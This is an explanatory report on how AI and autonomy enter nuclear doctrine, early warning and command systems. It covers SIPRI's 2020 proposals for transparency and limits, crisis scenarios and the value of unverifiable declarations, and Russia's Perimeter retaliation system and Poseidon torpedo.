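# AI and Autonomy in Nuclear Doctrine and Modernisation, and the Case for Arms Control Talks

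## Nuclear doctrine, modernisation and the places where AI enters

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, known as the P5). The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military artificial intelligence, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their doctrines contain little about how AI fits into nuclear modernisation. An earlier SIPRI study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), examined how the adoption of AI by nuclear-armed states could affect the risk of nuclear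 war and how policy might respond.

A nuclear doctrine is a state's official statement of what its nuclear weapons are for, when it might use them and who decides. The United States sets out its doctrine in the Nuclear Posture Review, last published in 2022. China declares that it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep the option of using them first. The leader alone can order a strike in France, Russia and the United States, but in China a collective body may have to agree. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch on warning of an attack, before the incoming weapons explode, while China and India normally store warheads apart from launchers. A false alarm is much more dangerous when forces are ready to launch on warning, because there is little time to find the mistake.

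Governments keep their nuclear doctrines deliberately vague so that their red lines deter attacks without limiting their own freedom of action. This makes explicit text on AI less likely, though doctrines do sometimes name technologies. Russia's 2024 revision, for example, includes attacks with uncrewed aircraft among those that might justify nuclear use.

### What modernisation replaces, and for how long

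Nuclear modernisation is the replacement or upgrading of warheads, missiles, submarines, aircraft, sensors and command systems. The American programme is the best documented. It covers nearly every component of the strategic forces, including the plants that make warheads and their plutonium cores. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts its cost at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years.

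Part of that money goes to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising American NC3 from 2025 to 2034. Researchers have studied NC3 modernisation less than that of missiles and bombers, and Hays (2026) set out to fill this gap in *On the Precipice*.

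NC3 equipment stays in service for decades. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, a patchwork that grew over decades and last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s. The president's flying command post, the E-4B, is a Boeing 747 from the 1970s, and its successor should become operational in the mid to late 2030s. The Navy aircraft that relays orders to submarines first arrived in 1989 and is due to keep flying until 2038. The system must stay on while engineers rebuild it, several military services own parts of it, and schedules slip. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported that Minuteman III missiles might also stay in service until they are 66 or even 80 years old, and that the Air Force wants an AI interface to the 60 or so disconnected systems that complicate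 their maintenance.

On that record, equipment that enters service in the 2030s could still be working in the 2080s. Software is easier to change than an airframe, and the Space Force periodically upgrades its radars and warning computers. But the layout tends to persist, and designers are now deciding which data reach which console and at which points a person has to act before anything further happens.

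### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engine within minutes of lift-off. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how software then compares the signal with preset thresholds and automatically generates an alert if the signal exceeds them. This software is already autonomous, meaning that it can carry out a task without human input once activated, although it does not need machine learning.

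The satellite also detects things that are not missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a declassified 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear operations. Later orders may have replaced the manual. It lists aurora and solar glare among the sources of noise, and it treats the rate of mistaken reports as adjustable, with the warning that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The acceptable rate is a policy choice. Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed when the threat is short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, but warning of an attack on the homeland has to be unambiguous.

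So a second, physically different kind of sensor must also detect the attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain provide this second check by tracking the missile in mid-flight. Computers combine data from both kinds of sensor and calculate the missile's trajectory, impact point and time to impact. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, then judge whether the event is real, partly by talking to each other on conference lines.

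The assessment goes to the Pentagon's command centre and to the president. A decision-support system (software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends options, for a human decision-maker) lays out responses and their consequences. If the president orders a strike, other software composes the encrypted order. Landlines, satellites, aircraft and very-low-frequency transmitters carry it to the forces, and the very-low-frequency signals can reach submerged submarines. Crews authenticate the message, and two people must act together to launch. Guidance software then steers the missile.

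As far as public sources show, most of the software in this account follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Such programs are predictable, and an engineer can trace an output back to the rule that produced it, but they cope badly with situations nobody foresaw. In machine learning, training instead adjusts a program's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples in the data. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. What machine learning could add differs from step to step.

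| Step | What machine learning could add | What autonomy could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Quicker separation of missiles from background noise | Release of the report with no operator |
| Confirming the attack | Fusion of more kinds of data; better sorting of warheads from decoys | Acceptance of matching sensors as proof, with no officer's judgement |
| Advising the leader | Forecasts, recommended options, target lists that change with new intelligence | A response chosen without the leader |
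| Sending the order | Detection of intruders; prediction of which links will fail | Rerouting around jamming or damage at machine speed |
| Launch and flight | Better navigation and target recognition | Launch with no crew; delivery vehicles that steer themselves |

The middle column largely follows the possibilities that Saltini, her co-authors and other analysts describe. The right-hand column mostly shows each step with the human action removed, and American officials reject its most serious entries. Rerouting is the exception, because people cannot redirect messages through a damaged network fast enough and few would object to a machine doing it.

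### Four uses inside nuclear systems

Machine learning fits most naturally into early warning and intelligence, because the work consists of finding patterns in more data than analysts can read. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chernavskikh, SIPRI, 2024) gives examples from the wider military field, including an Indian plan for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites and American spending on labelled satellite images. Few of its examples concern nuclear warning itself, which governments keep secret.

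Decision support is the more contentious use. Saltini and colleagues report that Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress called AI "central" to NC3 modernisation while leaving the decision on nuclear use to humans. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's wider command strategy gives AI a central role in efforts to "make sense" of incoming information and plans to integrate NC3 into the same scheme. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of the newest AI has begun, citing OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The agreement is thin evidence, because a laboratory can test a language model on research problems without any such model being used in a warning centre.

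Software can advise by describing a situation, predicting what comes next or prescribing a response. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that prediction is much more reliable when physics governs the outcome. A program can compute where a ballistic missile will land, but even with more data it may not be able to infer from troop movements whether an adversary means to attack.

All three kinds of advice invite automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Opaque software makes this worse, but even an officer who understands a program perfectly may have no time to check it. Human control is the general principle that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use. "Human in the loop" is a narrower requirement that a person act before a step goes ahead. A president who approves the top item on a machine-made list in six minutes has met the narrower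 requirement, but it is much less clear that the president, rather than the machine, made the decision. Operators who distrust the software may also make the opposite error and dismiss a correct warning.

The use of AI in communications and cyber defence is less disputed. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports a discussion among Air Force and Space Force officers, who thought AI could help orders arrive quickly and securely and assist with maintenance and logistics. A program that detects network intruders protects the president's ability to command without influencing the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it could still cause a serious failure, for instance by blocking a genuine message.

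In delivery systems, autonomy matters more than machine learning, because an uncrewed vehicle out of contact with its headquarters has to rely on its own software. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and the American B-21 bomber is designed to allow flight with or without a crew.

### AI that never touches a nuclear system

A government could keep AI out of all four areas and still unsettle its rivals by threatening their second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. States maintain this capability by hiding those forces, mostly submarines at sea and missiles on trucks. Conventional surveillance that can find them threatens a state's ability to retaliate, even if the surveillance system has no nuclear components.

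The United States announced in 2024 that it had fitted uncrewed underwater vehicles with commercial machine learning to detect threats, after one year of development. It is also studying with Britain and Australia how AI could speed up the tracking of Chinese submarines. China has invested in an underwater drone built to hunt submarines, and France is using AI to analyse underwater sound.

The worry is about strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces for fear of another. A state that doubts its submarines will survive may decide to fire early in a crisis or build more missiles in peacetime. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the main retaliatory forces of the technologically advanced powers to stay survivable in the near term, since finding a target is only part of destroying it. Smaller arsenals, such as those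 of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more vulnerable. But fear of a capability can undermine stability before the capability exists. Concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

Nuclear and conventional forces also share equipment, which analysts call entanglement. The same American satellites watch for nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires both kinds. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite, intended as part of a conventional war, could look to the victim like the start of a nuclear one.

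A doctrine that promised human control over launch would not restrict the other uses of AI in nuclear systems. Many of the agreements now under discussion would not restrict them either, which is one reason to distinguish arms control from confidence-building measures. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some means of checking compliance. The New START treaty, for example, capped American and Russian strategic weapons. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is far harder for software than for missile silos.

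### What holds adoption back

Chernavskikh argued in September 2024 that adoption was not inevitable and was unlikely to be universal. The models produced false answers that sounded confident, and their billions of parameters made it hard to trace an answer to its causes. He quotes the CIA's chief technology officer, who suggested treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend". An adversary could also corrupt the training data or feed a deployed system misleading inputs. Data on nuclear crises were scarce, and the United States and its allies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. Old command systems would need extensive modification to run a modern model. Some experts therefore expected nuclear forces to keep using hand-written rules.

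AI has improved a great deal since then, and the paper's account of what language models can do is out of date. That progress has weakened some of the obstacles it describes more than others. Better models make fewer mistakes, which helps, but operators probably also become less practised at catching the mistakes that remain. Better models do not fix the shortage of data on nuclear crises. Rocket launches and missile tests happen often enough to train a detector, but nuclear crises between modern states are few and no two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so a model that advises on escalation has to learn from fiction, war games and a handful of near misses.

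Nuclear systems may be becoming more exposed to cyberattack. Cortino and Murphy describe American nuclear communications moving onto internet-like networks that may not be proven under attack, and they warn that an adversary's AI could disrupt orders or sensor data. Militaries mostly use smaller models with modest computing needs, so the shortage of chips matters less than it first appears. It matters more for a state such as Russia if it wants large models for planning, because Russia relies on imported components and sanctions have disrupted its access to good ones.

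Modernisation removes the old hardware that makes AI difficult to add to nuclear command systems. According to Saltini and colleagues, China can adopt new technology faster because its command system is simpler and has no Cold War equipment to refit. The United States is replacing its old equipment piece by piece, and machine learning could be added to each new satellite ground station or command aircraft much more easily than before.

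## The 2020 SIPRI proposal to write AI into doctrine and discuss it

In June 2020 Boulanin and four SIPRI colleagues proposed that nuclear-armed states publish how they intend to use AI in their forces and what they will not use it for, and then discuss limits with one another. The proposal came at the end of a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The researchers collected public documents on AI and nuclear modernisation in eight states, leaving out Israel because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. They also held workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, each on rivalries in its region, and a fourth in New York. The authors and participants came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

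The workshops gathered opinions from AI specialists, scholars and arms control practitioners. These opinions are good evidence of what worries informed people in Moscow, Beijing or Islamabad, but weaker evidence of how a government would behave in a crisis.

### What the modernisation plans revealed

The researchers asked what each state's leaders wanted from military AI and what its armed forces had already adopted. They warned that governments may exaggerate or play down their progress.

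The United States was the most open of the eight, but its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI in American nuclear forces, and the only autonomous system it mentioned was Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. The researchers could list American projects that might one day matter to nuclear forces, such as Project Maven, which analysed surveillance video, and Deep Green, a planning aid for commanders, but they found no public account of the full role that AI would play in nuclear modernisation. The AI that American forces used at the time still ran on hand-written rules.

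The evidence for North Korea was thinner. The researchers turned to university journals, where they found a 2018 paper on detecting network intruders with neural networks. The paper shows that someone in Pyongyang knows the technique, but it indicates very little about the missile forces. The researchers found no public evidence of machine learning in the North Korean nuclear arsenal.

All eight states had made AI a priority, and Chinese and Russian documents often referred to American plans. But none had published much about what AI would or would not do in its nuclear systems. When governments wrote about the risks of military AI, they mostly discussed conventional and cyber weapons. In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for the study, Boulanin said that answers about when, how and by whom AI would be brought into nuclear forces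 "can only be speculative".

### What the researchers recommended

Boulanin and colleagues recommended four kinds of measure, which states could take one after another or all at once.

| Measure | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Raise awareness | Build a realistic and shared picture of the risks, with a common vocabulary, among officials, scholars, companies and civil society, including those of rival states |
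| Increase transparency | Publish national AI strategies, military AI policies and doctrines, and information about AI in nuclear forces |
| Solve problems together | Cooperate on AI safety and security, discuss ethics, and develop uses of AI that benefit everyone |
| Agree on limits | Discuss, and potentially adopt, technical, organisational and policy limits on AI in nuclear forces |

As a transparency measure, Boulanin and colleagues recommended that states disclose the strategies, policies and military doctrines that outline how they intend "to use—or not use" AI. For nuclear forces, they recommended "sharing information about how AI fits into future nuclear modernization plans", along with the limits a state sets, for instance through human control. A state that followed both recommendations would publish something close to a chapter on AI in its nuclear doctrine, though they did not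 ask for one.

The model for the SIPRI proposal was the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, which covers design and purchasing as well as use. The proposal also called for each government to name a contact point for military AI, since responsibility is usually spread across ministries and foreign officials do not know whom to call. It suggested that states tell one another about exercises, tests and peaceful seabed surveys that might look threatening.

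Among possible limits, the clearest candidate was a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control, an idea that seemed to make everyone at the workshops uncomfortable. The researchers singled out three further safeguards:

- robust testing of new AI-based systems;
- warning and surveillance that rely on more than one type of sensor, with different pattern-recognition algorithms;
- a check of the resulting information by properly trained people.

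They added that programs doing the same job should be trained on different data, because two programs with the same training may make the same mistake. They also favoured no-first-use pledges and lower alert levels, but admitted that Russia and the United States were unlikely to accept either. Some Russian and American participants did not agree that universal no-first-use would be a good thing.

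Choosing a forum was harder. A treaty could take decades to negotiate, while a government can adopt a unilateral measure quickly but drop it just as quickly. The researchers therefore saw confidence-building measures as a useful compromise. Academics could meet first, then academics and officials together, and finally officials alone, to negotiate. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, seemed to them the only suitable United Nations body because it can set up expert groups and draft resolutions. Non-Proliferation Treaty review meetings already had too much to discuss, and the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, had achieved nothing substantial in two decades. Most workshop participants thought it was too early for a new arms control treaty.

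### The argument for explicit doctrine

The argument starts from the fact that outsiders cannot tell whether an air defence system follows hand-written rules or learned from data unless its owner discloses it. Similarly, a remotely controlled drone looks much like an autonomous one. A planner responsible for a retaliatory force cannot safely assume that a rival is behind in AI, because being wrong could mean losing the whole force. If the rival has published nothing, the planner is likely to prepare for the worst.

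Preparing for the worst can itself be dangerous. A state that fears falling behind may lower its safety standards and field AI before it is ready. Boulanin and colleagues also expected that an insecure state might build more nuclear weapons, give up a restrained policy such as no-first-use, raise its alert level or automate retaliation. Workshop participants doubted that worry about AI alone would lead a state to raise its alert level, except where relations were already deteriorating badly.

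One of the study's own examples complicates its case for explicit doctrine. In 2014 the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, which presented AI as a key to future military superiority. According to research that Boulanin and colleagues cite, Russia planned to respond with a wide array of strategic and tactical nuclear weapons. Openness about ambitions can therefore alarm a rival as much as secrecy does. The case for explicit doctrine is a case for publishing limits on the use of AI, and a government that published only its ambitions might make matters worse.

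A published limit would also bind the state's own engineers and officers. An engineer who designs a warning console has to know whether an alert may pass straight to the launch crews. If doctrine requires an officer to take that step, the state can write the rule into the contract, test the system against it and drill crews in it. An officer who sees a breach can also cite the doctrine when reporting it.

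A useful doctrine would have to be specific enough to cover operators' training and displays as well as the presence of a human. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents although people were supervising them. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision fails when operators lack training or when the display gives them too poor a picture of events.

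Finally, published rules would give diplomats a starting point for talks. States had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and had struggled to specify which technical features worried them. If two states published their doctrines, negotiators could ask whether "human control" in each means that a person approves the launch, or that a person also checks the warning that led to it.

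### A crisis with and without published rules

Imagine two states, A and B, that both keep missiles ready to launch on warning. Officials in each have read reports that the other is buying machine-learning software for its warning centres. Both states still require officers to confirm an alert with a second kind of sensor, but neither has made this public.

One night, B's underwater sensors detect an unknown object near a naval base. A workshop participant devised this opening, setting it at the Russian port of Murmansk. In that scenario, the object is a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear US ally, which has lost control of it and has not told Washington. B cannot tell whether the object is a drone, a submarine or a torpedo, so it puts its naval and air forces on high alert. A notices and does the same.

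A's forces reacted within minutes, and B's generals wonder whether a person or software gave the order. If computers are raising A's alert level, a false alarm might lead to a launch before anyone in A's government intervenes. B disperses its mobile missiles and tells the crews to expect shorter notice. A's analysts see how quickly the missiles moved and suspect the same of B. Each government now fears the other's machines as well as its intentions. A call between the leaders may not calm them, because each doubts that the other is in control. If a warning screen then shows a launch, officers who would have dismissed it in a quiet week will find it easier to believe.

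Suppose instead that both states had published three rules a year earlier. Under the first, software may not raise the alert level or release a weapon without an officer's order. Under the second, a warning of attack counts only if two kinds of sensor confirm it. Under the third, each state will report lost underwater vehicles, both its own and its allies', to a contact office in the other state.

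The drone still drifts towards the base, and B still goes on alert, because doctrine doesn't help it identify an object in dark water. If the ally has told A about the loss, A can call B, which may end the crisis. If the ally has told nobody, both sides raise their alert levels and the rules help less. But B's generals now have some reason to think that people, rather than an AI system, ordered A's alert, and that A will wait for its radar data before acting on a satellite report. That gives B a reason to wait too, and makes it worth trying to call A's leader.

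All this depends on B believing what A has published. Publishing the rules also reveals to B that A will wait for a second sensor, so if B's government did want to attack, it would know to blind the radars first.

### Ambiguity as a deterrent

Defenders of secrecy could build on that last point by arguing that explaining how a state confirms an attack helps an enemy to deceive or disable the process. A state that fears a strike on its leadership may also want its rivals to suspect that its missiles would launch even if the strike succeeded. Boulanin and colleagues thought this motive might tempt North Korea, for example, to adopt automation or make provocative statements about it.

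A government can answer much of this by staying vague about what would provoke a nuclear strike while being clear about who would order one. Vague red lines make an adversary cautious, but vagueness about automation also makes it fear a strike that nobody chose. The adversary cannot avoid such a strike by behaving well, so in a bad enough crisis it may decide to fire first. A state can promise that an officer will review every alert without publishing radar frequencies or the thresholds in its software.

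The reply is less persuasive for a state with a small arsenal and a vulnerable leadership, which may judge the risk of an accident worth taking. Whether a threat of automated retaliation deters anyone is partly an empirical question, and researchers have since begun to test it in simulated crises.

### Promises that nobody can inspect

A declaration is also easy to fake, since a state that had secretly automated its warning system could publish the same reassurance as any other. To check it, inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system, and Boulanin and colleagues thought it unlikely that any nuclear-armed state would let them. They suggested that a ban might have to do without verification, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. That precedent is discouraging because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach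 of it.

Still, a declaration does not need to be proof to be worth something. It carries information if honest states are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Take some invented numbers. B believes there is a 40 per cent chance that A has automated its warning system. B also expects that a state which has not automated would publish a rule against automation 80 per cent of the time, and that a state which has automated would do so 40 per cent of the time, because a leaked contract or a defector could expose the lie. If A publishes the rule, B's estimate should fall to

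(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.25.

If A stays silent, the estimate should rise to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

If both kinds of state would publish equally often, the estimate stays at 40 per cent and the declaration is worthless.

So the value of a declaration depends on how risky it would be to lie. Lying is riskier where legislators question officials, auditors read contracts and journalists talk to engineers. It is less risky in a closed state, so rivals should give that state's promises less weight. Governments can make lying riskier for themselves by declaring specific rules, which leave traces in budgets, exercises and training manuals that general assurances do not. But detail is what secretive governments least want to give, a problem that SIPRI researchers took up again in their 2025 proposals on governance.

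### AI as a source of stability

The last objection is that limits on AI could make nuclear forces more dangerous. Boulanin and colleagues themselves list several ways AI might strengthen strategic stability. Better sensors and analysis could give leaders a clearer picture and more time to decide. Software could predict equipment failures and protect command networks from intruders. Uncrewed submarines and hypersonic weapons could make a state more confident that its forces would survive an attack. Leaders could rehearse crises in more realistic war games. Machine learning could also help inspectors, for instance by improving the seismic monitoring that detects nuclear tests.

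The researchers thought AI's effect on stability would vary by region. AI that widened the gap between a strong state and a weak one would probably be destabilising, but it could be stabilising if it helped the weaker side protect its forces.

The case for better warning is strong but easy to overstate. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. The satellite had made a recognition error that a better-trained detector might have avoided.

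Two American false alarms had other causes. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of three command posts. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced reports of an attack in which the number of missiles kept changing. Better missile recognition would not have prevented either alarm, but a program that compared the displays with the raw sensor data might have exposed them sooner. In both cases, officers checked the data themselves and found no attack.

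A Russian expert at the workshops said incidents like Petrov's "actually happen all the time", and states with forces on alert have learned to cross-check. Others replied that a poorer or more frightened state might skip the checks. They also worried that a system with a better record would increase automation bias.

The extra time may not last. Boulanin and colleagues argue that systems that help commanders decide faster also speed up the fighting, which leaves commanders with less time and a need for still more automation. Explicit doctrine could help preserve the extra time. A state could welcome AI in its warning centres and also require officers to spend any minutes gained on confirming that an attack is real. The objection counts against a blanket ban on AI, but the SIPRI researchers never proposed one.

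Surveillance is more difficult, because the same sensors can reassure one state and threaten another. Naval experts were extremely sceptical that drones would soon find missile submarines in the open ocean. But drones could watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach their patrol areas. This is a particular concern for China, France, India and Britain because their fleets are small.

### Military AI outside the nuclear forces

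Such worries had become central to the subject by 2025. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Chernavskikh and Palayer, concentrates on AI that armed forces use for conventional purposes. Part of the 2020 agenda had advanced by then, because just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use.

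The paper distinguishes accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation to nuclear war. Accidental escalation follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and deliberate when a state means to escalate, perhaps because it fears losing its forces. A pledge to keep launch under human control mainly guards against accidental escalation. It gives much less protection if a conventional strike happens to hit part of a nuclear command system, or if a leader in full control of the arsenal decides to use it before an enemy can destroy it.

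The 2020 study also underestimated how soon the latest advances would become military capabilities, which it expected to take many years, if not decades. SIPRI reports that within five years Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Those targets were part of Russia's nuclear forces, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and so no nuclear doctrine to which it could add a rule. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states published excellent doctrines, they would not cover that case.

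Chernavskikh and Palayer worry less that conventional decision-support systems will replace human decision-makers than that they will erode the conditions in which people can exercise judgement. They suggest several layers of human authorisation before any nuclear use, training standards for users of military AI, and cross-checks between different sources and systems. They also mention military hotlines and notification regimes. These are directions for further work more than finished proposals, and the authors want researchers to develop detailed crisis scenarios first.

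Some of the limits that Boulanin and colleagues considered in 2020 reached beyond nuclear systems. States could keep autonomous surveillance craft out of agreed areas, or limit how long they operate. They could also agree not to use AI-enabled cyberattacks or faked recordings to interfere with nuclear command. An exclusion zone for drones would do more to reassure a state worried about its submarines than any promise about launch authority. It would also be harder to negotiate, because a navy that withdraws its drones from a strait can no longer track the submarines passing through it, whereas a government that never intended to automate its missiles gives up almost nothing by saying so.

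## Russia: automated retaliation and an autonomous nuclear torpedo

Russia would give up more than most nuclear powers by promising not to automate retaliation. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for striking back after the country's leaders are dead, and it is testing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed drone that could cross an ocean underwater without anyone steering it. Soviet engineers built Perimeter without machine learning, so a nuclear force can be heavily automated without modern AI.

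### Fear of a disarming strike

Soviet planners in the 1970s worried about an attack that would kill the leadership and cut its links to the missile forces before anyone could order retaliation. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) cites the American nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks this fear came naturally to such a hierarchical state, because everything below the leadership might stop working if the leadership disappeared.

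Russian commentators still give this reason. In Тюлюбаева's *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"* (2026), on the state news site Vesti, Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok argued that Perimeter exists to deny an adversary any hope of escaping retaliation by paralysing the leadership. Conventional weapons add to the worry. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy and is quoted in Есина's *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (2026), connects recent work on Perimeter's bunker with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

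Serving officials say little about Perimeter, but the same fear appears in Russia's published nuclear doctrine, the Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The doctrine, which President Putin approved in November 2024, lists missile defences and precise non-nuclear weapons among the main military risks. It also allows nuclear use in reply to attacks on infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. Poseidon reflects the same thinking, since Putin presented it in 2018 as one of several weapons that could get past American missile defences.

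Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, gave another reason, which WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* takes from *Wired*. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning may launch at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate, but can wait if retaliation is certain. This would help explain why Moscow kept the system secret, since a secret system cannot deter an enemy but can still calm the people who know about it. Yarynich had some reason to present his own work favourably, but the logic seems sound as long as the leaders trust the system.

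### How Perimeter works

Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that Soviet forces planned from the early 1970s mainly to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, and that Russia by all indications still does. When the early-warning system detects an attack, the leadership can issue a "preliminary command". This opens the channels through which a launch order can pass, but does not launch anything itself. Reserve command posts then wait for the launch order.

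If no order comes, a reserve post can issue one, provided it has lost contact with the leadership and has confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In Yarynich's account, as retold in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor for explosions, and the program then tries to contact political and military leaders. If nobody answers, the authority to launch passes to officers in a bunker.

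After the officers act, the process runs largely without people. Command missiles, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads, launch and broadcast the order as they fly across the country. Surviving missiles in silos launch when they receive the order, with no action by their crews. Later versions can also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

American intelligence watched part of this sequence in a test on 13 November 1984, when two Soviet missiles flew 40 minutes apart. Blair, the American researcher who made the system public, wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders died (Blair, 1993). His source, Yarynich, later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision to launch.

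So a false alarm from a satellite should not be enough to start a launch through Perimeter, because no explosions would follow. But fault trees for accidental nuclear war drawn up by RAND, an American research institute, treat a false indication of attack from Perimeter as a separate route from an ordinary false alarm. In a conventional war, bombing could cut communications with Moscow, and a nuclear weapon could explode by accident or in a limited strike. Both conditions would then be met, although nobody had tried to destroy Russia.

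### What is in dispute about Perimeter today

In September 2026 three news organisations reported on Object 1335, a command post that is part of the system and sits inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show a building programme between 2018 and 2024, with enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable.

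Although the records are good evidence of construction, they do little to support the claim of "reactivation". Podvig points to a poster that the Dossier Center, another of the three organisations, found on the bunker's history. It shows that the bunker had been operating for some time and never shut down. He sees no sign that the upgrade changed the bunker's function. BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), a Russian report on the affair, notes that the investigators could not confirm what individual parts of the site are for.

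The other dispute concerns the officers in the bunker. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade, wrote that the system can now operate in "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, a person makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, the leadership switches the system on and the launch order follows once the conditions are met.

In a Soviet memorandum, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched to the automatic mode only when war seemed imminent, and would have told the adversary. The memorandum implies that the system did not work that way at the time. Podvig says the technical capability already existed in the 1980s, but he knows of no document showing that the Soviet Union ever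 used it.

Khodorkovsky considers the difference between the two modes enormous, because a person can hesitate and check again. Podvig thinks it is fairly small, because if an officer is instructed to turn a key when a red light comes on, replacing the officer with a wire changes little.

How much the officer adds as a safeguard depends largely on what the officer can find out beyond the sensor readings. Podvig recounts a case from Yarynich's book in which the headquarters of the missile forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division carried out the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. It was an ordinary day, and those commanders could see no other sign of an attack. An officer under a mountain, with dead phone lines and sensors registering explosions, would have much less information to judge by. A human in the loop therefore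 provides some protection, but probably less at this step than at the earlier ones. Podvig worries more about automation in judging early-warning data and issuing the preliminary command. Those steps are already partly automated, and their operators may simply accept what the screen shows.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is a torpedo-shaped drone with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives its length as 24 metres, its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. Its purpose is to hit coastal targets after the first exchange of a nuclear war.

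The torpedo needs autonomy because seawater absorbs radio waves. Very-low-frequency signals reach only some tens of metres below the surface, and satellite navigation signals barely penetrate it. A torpedo at 1,000 metres therefore has to find its own position, avoid the seabed and run its reactor with no engineer on board. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a 10,000-kilometre journey would take more than four days. Hand-written software could do most of this, as it has long guided missiles and torpedoes.

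The length of the journey makes recall a serious problem. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile either, but it arrives within about half an hour. Governments could agree on a ceasefire while a Poseidon still had three days to travel. Its designers could make it rise at set times to listen for a cancellation, but it would then lose the protection of depth. They could instead make it wait for a second order before exploding, but an enemy could then disarm it by destroying the transmitter, which is what Russia fears. Either option makes retaliation less certain, so a government that wants guaranteed retaliation has a reason to leave recall out. There seems to be no public description of Russia's choice.

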